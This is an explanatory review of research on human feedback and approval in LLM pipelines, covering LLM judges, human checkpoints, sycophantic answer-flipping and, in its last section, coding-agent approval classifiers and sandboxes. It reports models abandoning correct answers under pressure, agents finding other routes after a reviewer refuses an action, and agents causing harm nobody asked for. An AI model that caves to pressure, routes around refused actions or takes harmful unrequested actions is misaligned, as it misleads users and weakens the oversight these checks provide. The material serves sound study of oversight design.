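The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised the planted errors, the judge chose the version written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the version written with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. In real conversations, it chose the versions without feedback more often for both models.

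This preference would be reasonable if both versions had fixed the error and the one without feedback was better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. The table shows how often the judge chose the corrected version.

| Model that revised the answer | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
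| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% of 205 | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% of 574 | 54.0% of 274 |

For Gemini's revisions of real conversations, the judge chose the uncorrected version 62.8% of the time. That figure depends on the same unreliable grades as before, because the grader decided which version counted as corrected. The figures for planted errors are more trustworthy, and they also show the judge failing to choose the corrected version in nearly half of Gemini's cases.

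The researchers' explanation is that a model is worst at judging fixes for errors it cannot correct itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions, one made with feedback and one without, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A model that doesn't know which software library a task requires can't replace the wrong one or recognise the right one. Some errors may be harder for every model, but either way, an LLM judge is least reliable on the errors where human feedback is most needed.

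Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the original answers with the spoiled versions, which were identical apart from the planted error, and chose the original more than 98% of the time. Even if all its mistakes were among the 205 difficult cases, it chose correctly in at least three-quarters of them. Yet between two full revisions in those same cases, it chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. The other changes in the revisions probably distracted it. Revisions with feedback contained more changes to facts, logic and completeness, while those without it contained more changes to tone and layout.

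A feedback step may therefore look useless even when it is working if a builder tests it by asking an LLM judge which version is better. It is safer to tell the judge what the person objected to and ask whether the revision fixed it. The grader in the main experiment worked this way, and it agreed well with people on planted errors.

### Research pipelines with human checkpoints

In a long pipeline, a person can correct a plan before later steps rely on it. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a pipeline that takes a research idea, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper. The pipeline can run alone or stop after each stage so that a researcher can accept the work or send it back with notes.

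The pipeline wrote 15 papers without human input, using three OpenAI models on five questions. Ten doctoral students reviewed three papers each and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 10. Outside reviewers gave the papers written with human checkpoints 4.38. Those papers relied almost entirely on one of the three models, o1-mini, but the choice of model does not explain the gain, because o1-mini's papers without checkpoints also averaged 3.8.

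Chance or stricter reviewers might explain the difference. The average scores for the checkpoint papers are multiples of a quarter point, which suggests that only four papers were on the set questions and four on topics the researchers chose. If so, the whole difference comes from fewer than five points across eight reviews. The three models are also old, and newer ones may need less help or make better use of it.

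The checkpoints raised the scores for technical quality and soundness most, but barely changed those for significance and contribution. Even with human help, the papers scored well below the average of 5.85 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. LLM reviewers gave the autonomous papers 6.1, overrating them by 2.3 points, about four times the gain from adding people. A builder who relied on the LLM reviewers would have seen no need for checkpoints.

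The researchers who steered the pipeline were less impressed than the outside reviewers. They rated the quality of the experiments 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for o1-mini's autonomous papers, and also gave lower ratings for usefulness. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to how hard it was to get the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. The lower ratings don't show that steering made the experiments worse, because different people rated the two sets of papers, and someone with a particular experiment in mind is likely to judge more harshly than a student reading a finished report.

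*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.3-codex, on ten machine-learning topics. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10, and the acceptance rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper. The pipeline had two of eight valid papers accepted (25%) without human input, and seven of eight (87.5%) with human guidance at six important decisions.

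On one topic, the pipeline compared methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. Without human guidance, it reported identical results for all eight methods and still wrote a complete paper. Its automatic check accepted the numbers because they were real measurements. With guidance, it had to check whether the methods produced different results, and the second paper contained a meaningful comparison.

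Involving a person at all 23 stages of the pipeline helped less. Only five of ten papers passed, even though the guidance at the important decisions was the same. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes this to the additional approvals adding "noise without information". But with so few topics, the difference between seven of eight and five of ten could easily be chance. The paper also gives two different counts of interventions for each version (six and 19 for the targeted one, 23 and 29 for the one that stopped at every stage), so it is a poor guide to how much human work each needs.

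### People who can take over

A person can do part of the task instead of commenting. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension in which an agent proposes each click or piece of typing. The extension shows the proposal for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, take a few steps and hand control back.

Three of the paper's authors tried it on 27 web tasks. In one task, the agent could not find the right forum in a long list, so the person opened the forum and let the agent find the post.

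| | Tasks completed | Human steps per task | Human share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.1 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.2 | 47% |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 100% |

GPT-4o's success rate nearly doubled with just over one human step per task. But a person who takes 15% of the steps may do much more than 15% of the work, because they have to watch the other 85% to know when to intervene. The users also knew the system well, and ordinary users might notice errors later. The advantage over a person working alone was six points, which is small for 27 tasks.

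*ProSoftArena* (2026) found a similar effect in a code editor. When a person could take over at will, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate at one difficulty level rose from 6.7% to 66.7%. When the person could help only if the agent asked, the gains were small because the agent rarely asked.

### When the person did not help

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and negotiation. GPT-4.1 played the human partner, so the results may not hold for real people. The researchers also designed the tasks so that human participation would matter, for example by giving the simulated person information that the agent needed. Working with this partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points across the six types of task. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points as the agent, while Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing. Llama often failed to produce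 a usable result, and advice could not make up for that.

The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate GPT-4.1's fix rate and break rate. It completed 90 of the 397 tasks alone. With the simulated person, it completed 73 of the 307 tasks it had failed alone (a 24% fix rate) but failed 22 of the 90 it had completed (a 24% break rate). On airline tasks, it lost four of its five successes and gained two.

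Under the accounting rule, gains and losses at those rates cancel out when the starting success rate is about 49%. GPT-4.1 started at 23%, so the partnership helped largely because the agent was failing most of its tasks. A current model would start much higher and have less to gain, although its fix and break rates would also differ. Some of the 22 lost tasks may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than harm from the partner.

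Extra help sometimes made results worse. In a further test, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for questions. GPT-4.1 completed 19 coding tasks that it had failed when the person waited, but failed six that it had completed. On research tasks it gained eight and lost seven. Wu and colleagues attributed the losses to premature, redundant or distracting input. Help can also come too late. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, human intervention was much less effective once the customer was already upset (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026).

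### When the model is better than the person

Most of these experiments compare a model working alone with a model that has human help. CowPilot also measured people working alone. Human help raised Llama's success rate from 4% to 81%, but people did better without Llama, succeeding 89% of the time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23).

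The result depended heavily on which one that was. When people were better alone than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
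|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, much like a reviewer at the end of a pipeline. They have to recognise when the AI is wrong, and someone who is bad at the task is likely to be bad at that too. If the participants had corrected a third of the AI's mistakes on hotel reviews, accuracy would have risen 9 points, from 73% to 82%. To finish at 69%, they would then have had to lose 13 points by overruling right answers.

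This probably explains much of the conflict between the meta-analysis and the experiments on feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues supplied feedback from a source that knew what the error was. The participants who judged hotel reviews had to work out for themselves whether the AI was wrong, and they were worse at it than the AI. In the refund pipeline, a reviewer who knows about the unwritten Christmas extension resembles Don-Yehiya and colleagues' feedback source. A reviewer who only rereads the order record is more like the hotel-review participants and may introduce as many errors as they remove.

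The type of task also seemed to matter. When the task was to choose among fixed options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were too few such results to rule out chance. A reviewer who rewrites a draft may be more useful than one who decides whether a refund is valid, although the two types of task were studied in different experiments.

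Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 mostly new papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

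The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The experiments also varied so widely that builders can infer little from the average about any particular pipeline. Still, the average gives them a reason to measure the model alone before assuming that a reviewer will improve its results.

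The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison, too, is between different experiments, so something other than the division of labour may have caused the better results. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance. The shop could divide the work by letting the pipeline calculate refunds and asking staff only about facts missing from its records.

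Reviewers may also improve if they find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

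When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answers, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they received both explanations and answers, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the data were also consistent with no effect. No experiment had varied whether participants learned the answers, so this is only weak evidence that telling them helps. A shop could test this cheaply by showing some of its reviewers which of their past decisions were wrong, then comparing their later decisions with those of the other reviewers.

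## Writing and timing feedback so that the model can use it

Suppose a customer buys a $120 jacket at 20% off, pays $96 and sends it back. The refund pipeline drafts a reply that offers her $120, and a reviewer notices the mistake. The reviewer's comment can leave the model with more or less of the work:

| Comment | What the model still has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This is wrong." | Find the error and correct it | It changes the return date and leaves the $120 |
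| "The refund ignores the discount." | Work out the right amount | It takes the 20% off twice |
| "Refund $96, which is what she paid." | Copy the amount and adjust the rest of the reply | It leaves in a sentence about "the full $120" |

The third comment leaves the model the least to do. That probably matters most for small models, which gained more from feedback than large ones in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. But "Refund $96" corrects only one reply. The shop can add the slightly longer "Refund what the customer paid, not the list price" to the prompt for every later request. The longer comment also gives a reason that a program can check against the order record, which is useful because reviewers make mistakes too.

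### How much detail to give

Models often revise badly because they don't know which requirements they have missed. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays, law questions and maths. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 29.5% of the problems at first and on 31.3% after four revisions without help. When it received the whole checklist, with no indication of which items it had missed, it reached 75.8%. When it received only the missed items, it reached 94.7%.

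Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the requirements, and a builder can get some of it without a reviewer by putting the requirements into the first prompt. General requirements would probably help less than these checklists. LLMs wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may have given away part of the solution.

When models received feedback on half of the checklist, they usually met those requirements but still struggled with the rest. A reviewer who points out that an amount is wrong therefore can't count on the model to notice that the customer's name is wrong too.

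Detailed comments may also add little to automated feedback such as test results. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired 57.9% of faulty programs when given test results and 62.9% when given expert-style comments from an LLM that knew the right solution. With a mixture of several kinds of feedback, they repaired 63.6%. If the pipeline already runs tests, a reviewer's time may be better spent on faults that the tests can't detect.

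### Pointing to the error

A reviewer who doesn't know how to fix an error may still know where it is. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing the location helps. They used step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle. A program cut each solution off just before the first faulty step. The model had up to eight attempts to replace that step with a different one, then continued from there.

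On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, having the model retry from its mistake corrected 43.9% of wrong answers. Retrying from a random step corrected 20.4%, so about half of the gain might have come from trying again at all. On puzzles about matching brackets, retrying from the mistake corrected 18.1% of wrong answers, compared with 5.2% from a random step. Retrying from a random step also made 15.9% of right answers wrong, compared with 6.8% from the mistake.

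Some right answers became wrong even when the model was given the true location of the mistake, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the shuffled-objects puzzles, their method would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The second figure is rough because it depends on a sample of 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

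Telling a model where its mistake is can help if the location is correct. Li reported that location hints made correction worse, but those hints were the models' own guesses. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, even the best model, GPT-4, located the error correctly only 52.9% of the time, while simulations suggested that the correction method needs 60% to 70% accuracy for most of the puzzles. The human annotators, who had no special expertise, almost always agreed on where the first mistake was.

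A separate program may be able to point out where a model's answer is wrong. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers within three tries when told only that they were wrong. It corrected more when a trained detector marked the suspect words.

### Commenting or editing

Reviewers usually give feedback by sending the model another message, which leaves the faulty draft in the conversation. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model may then spoil parts that were right, repeat the mistake, or correct it but introduce a new error further on. The paper proposes editing the faulty sentence directly, deleting whatever depends on it and having the model continue from there. In the refund reply, the reviewer would change $120 to $96, delete the rest of the paragraph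 and let the model finish it.

They compared this with ordinary comments over ten rounds. They also tried an intermediate version, in which the model received the edited draft as a new message in the existing conversation. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the last round.

| Test and model | Comment | Edited draft in a message | Continuing from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
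| Hard maths, Gemma 3 4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement on the science questions in GPQA came from the edit itself, but on the maths problems, removing the old draft from the conversation mattered more. GPT-5-mini made the edits and is much stronger than the two models whose drafts it edited, so some of the improvement probably came from its work. A person who edits a draft also does part of the model's job, but this may be less tiring than explaining the same correction several times. In a small user study, experts who revised summaries reported less fatigue and more satisfaction when they could edit directly, and gave the highest ratings to a combination of edits and comments.

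The model can continue from an edit only if the interface lets the builder write the start of the model's reply, which the "Wait" trick also required. If the interface doesn't allow this, sending the edited draft in a message is a reasonable substitute.

### What each form costs the reviewer

More informative feedback usually takes longer to write, and people may not keep giving it. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026), 136 people spent up to 30 minutes checking descriptions of short videos. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing them, or writing freely.

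Yes/no answers were the fastest to give, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, with no significant difference between them. Free text received the highest quality scores overall, partly because the scoring gave extra credit for added details, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell below that of marking or replacing words. The participants were mostly students working for course credit, and paid reviewers might stay careful for longer. Still, a team that wants written explanations would be wise to ask for them in short sessions.

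Shahriari and colleagues then used the feedback to train two models that judge whether a description fits a video. Because they used it for training, the results may not carry over to comments in a running pipeline. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
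| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Yes/no answers produced most of the gain at the lowest cost. The test used only ten videos, so the ranking of the other methods is uncertain. The prompts also included the reviewer's feedback, so a model may have scored well partly by repeating the reviewer's verdict.

The researchers also tried to save reviewers' time by having an LLM expand the shorter forms into full sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when reviewers had supplied the replacement words. When they had only answered yes or no, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because the LLM had to invent what was wrong. A builder should be wary of having a model turn a thumbs-down into an explanation for the next step to act on.

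### When to give direction

Feedback can begin before there is a draft. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Autoresearch* with AutoBenchmark, a system in which an agent builds benchmarks, or sets of test tasks for AI models. The agent writes ten tasks, sees how well two models solve them and revises the tasks over ten rounds. LLM judges reject versions that are invalid or impossible to solve. The aim is a valid benchmark that is hard for models, so lower model scores are better.

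One of the benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, covers whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 83.1 on the version that the agent built from a one-sentence aim and 65.9 on the version built when a person had supplied a detailed specification and a curated list of sources. On Graveyard Bench, which tests whether models avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4, respectively. Graveyard Bench has only ten tasks, so this smaller gap amounts to less than one task.

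Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on a benchmark that the agent built with no human direction. That score comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject, so it is weak evidence of what the one-sentence aim added. For two of the three other models that attempted Rebuttal Bench, the aim made a difference of no more than one point.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the detailed instructions from that of the sources that came with them. Good sources might account for most of the improvement, and they are often easier to supply than detailed instructions. In the refund pipeline, attaching the current returns policy might help more than a page of advice on how to apply it.

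Direction also helped after work had begun. For a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make model training worse, the agent had stalled after five rounds, with one of the models still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues split the run in two at the sixth round. One copy continued alone, while the other received three instructions:

- Give the model being tested a job that takes several hours.
- Build the task from complete source files instead of excerpts.
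- Grade the repair by testing how the program behaves, instead of using a fixed checker.

With these instructions, that model's score fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in the copy that continued alone. The tasks were also harder for a model that had played no part in the revisions, which scored 48.8 instead of 83.8. The instructions told the agent how to build the benchmark without changing what it was meant to measure, and the person could base them on five rounds of results.

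This was one split of one run, and nobody tested whether the same instructions would have worked as well at the start. Still, it suggests that on long tasks a person could sensibly settle the requirements and sources first, then return when the results stop improving. Reviewing every round would take more work, and constant involvement showed no sign of working better in the research pipelines described earlier.

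### How many rounds to allow

Even good feedback may not get a model to the right answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten tries at each question, with feedback after every wrong answer. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. The feedback took one of three forms: a statement that the answer was wrong, the model's own analysis after seeing the right answer, or an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini, which had also seen the right answer. The analyses could explain the error, but a filter removed the final answer from them.

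Better feedback improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's analysis, 26.7 points more than with feedback that only marked its answers wrong. But progress was fastest in the first two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy that models could reach on AIME if they used all the feedback correctly, and even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below it.

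The researchers used an LLM to classify the questions that the two Claude versions never got right. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test and model, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. On one test, it attributed about 30% to poor feedback, although the feedback model had access to the right answers. Jiang and colleagues call the failure to use good feedback "resistance", but some of it may be inability. Identifying the faulty step won't necessarily help a model that can't multiply correctly in an unfamiliar number system.

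RefineBench reports more favourable results for somewhat newer models. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every requirement when the models received the missed checklist items after each attempt.

| Model | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
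| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |

These results show that some models can use nearly all of their feedback when it is very explicit. They don't overturn *Feedback Friction*, because a missed checklist item can come close to telling the model what to write. GPT-5 started well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and finished 19 points behind, so a model's first answers are a poor guide to how well it will use feedback. In both experiments the early rounds brought most of the gain, so two or three rounds is a reasonable starting limit, which a builder can adjust after testing the pipeline's own model.

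A feedback loop also gives the model extra attempts, which may help even without feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports large gains on 32 hard programming problems when models received error messages and failed tests over several rounds, but it compares these results with a single attempt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave three small code models the same number of attempts with and without feedback, and no kind of feedback beat starting afresh. Larger models probably use feedback better, but *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) attributes only 47.7% of the corrections in its experiments to the feedback itself. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of independent attempts without feedback and use the same test to choose among them.

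### Repeated answers and cosmetic edits

The clearest sign that feedback isn't working is that the model repeats an answer the reviewer has already rejected. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that ruled out each rejected option would need at most four tries, but Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two wrong options. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected worked better, although accuracy still fell short of the target.

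Small agents can do the same with actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters were more likely to make a tool call, such as a database query, when they had a record of the same call failing. This is probably because the models copy the text of the call from the record. Ordinary code can block an identical call or answer. The pipeline can then try another model, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models mostly got stuck on different questions.

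A model may also polish the text and leave the fault in place. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) had models list the weaknesses of research papers and revise their lists after criticism from an LLM judge. Llama 3 8B's revised lists were more polished, but their coverage of the weaknesses they should have included fell by 12.6 points. The model had refined the items it already had instead of looking for new ones. In the refund example, this would mean a warmer apology with the same $120. Comparing the amounts, dates and names in the two drafts is a much faster way to catch this than rereading them.

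### Giving in to mistaken feedback

A reviewer may object to a correct reply. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models respond to objections. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a question, received a challenge that contained no new information, and then gave a final answer. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

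The loss of accuracy depended on the wording. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. A reviewer who only wants the model to check something should therefore ask a neutral question.

The same model can give in to mistaken feedback and fail to use correct feedback, because changing an answer is easier than finding the right one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

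Some models do better when they have room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models' answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens (perhaps 70 words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. In the FlipFlop experiment, half of the replies to the challenge had 36 words or fewer, so those models probably did little new reasoning.

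However, reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. *Not One Belief* (2026), which tested short factual questions, found that challenges that gave no new information turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones.

Recent models still differ widely in how often they reject a correct solution when a user disputes it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to engineering problems, along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong and claimed that friends, a professor and the textbook all had a different result. Among problems that a model had solved by itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of all the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The benchmark did not test the same solutions with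 a neutral question, so some of these rejections may have had nothing to do with the pressure.

In *FIGS* (2026), a system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight recent models less likely to give in to users, but it also made most of them colder or more paternalistic. That change in tone might be acceptable in a model that only reads reviewers' comments, but less so in one that writes to customers. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason and saw no measurable effect, but tested this only with the 96-token limit.

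A safer design has reviewers give the evidence for a correction and the pipeline check it. If a reviewer writes "Refund $120, she paid full price" and the order record shows she paid $96, the pipeline should return the comment to the reviewer with the record attached, before the model changes a correct reply.

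## Asking a person to approve actions

The other job for people in a pipeline is to stop harmful actions. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so these agents usually asked the programmer for approval before running commands. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system that gives most of these approval decisions to a second model.

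### From approval prompts to automatic checks

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear old reports out of a project. Claude Code looks through the files and proposes a command that deletes a folder. Before running the command, it shows it to the programmer, who can allow it, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask about such commands again. The command includes the folder's name, but the programmer has to know or look up what is in the folder.

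A long session may bring dozens of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

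Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. The agent can read and search files immediately. It can also edit files inside the project immediately, because the programmer can usually undo those edits from the version history. Almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow something it should block.

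When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the person.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, works with its coding agent Codex, which runs most commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and changes to files outside it. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds another route in four of those seven cases, so a person has to deal with three actions instead of 720. The sandbox removes far more approval prompts than the reviewer does.

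### One dangerous command per tester

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

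The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

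Using both a person and the automatic check would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, and the person would have had to answer every prompt that the check is supposed to remove.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore overstate how much they add after another check has removed the obvious cases.

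The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may be because testers who click quickly see more prompts and so account for more of the late results. A similar decline in refund approvals would be a problem for the shop, because a supervisor who spends a minute on each payment passes the fiftieth within an hour, with most of the day's 2,000 still to review.

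Anthropic's account of the study doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The closest figure is from Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, where auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and its quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. Auto mode clearly doesn't reach its catch rate by blocking everything, although the employees' work and the version of auto mode differed from those in the August study.

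### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of real internal work. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

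A plan is easier for the user to judge than a command. It is usually in ordinary language, and it comes before the work has started. The user also knows what they want, which the agent can only infer. To judge a command, the user needs to know what it will do to the files on this particular computer, and the agent may well know more about that than they do. In the studies of human feedback, people also helped most when they had information the model lacked.

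The two rejection rates measure different things, though. A user who rejects a plan may only want the work done differently, while a user who rejects a command is more likely to think it unsafe. Plans may also deserve rejection more often. And the 39% doesn't show how many users would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found a similar gap between checking code and checking actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't prevent careless approval, though it may not cause it either, since heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also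 see more prompts.

The developers in the survey still stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users did. These experienced users seem to have moved from approving single steps to monitoring the overall direction of the work.

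The shop could apply this by asking a supervisor to approve a plan, such as "refund everyone who bought the recalled kettle, at the price they paid", instead of 140 separate payments. The supervisor can judge whether the recall covers those customers. Code should still compare each payment with the order record, because the agent may make mistakes carrying out a sound plan.

### Serious harm in real sessions

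Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All of them came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

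Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users in this test chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, so the groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. A model did the grading, and it may have made mistakes.

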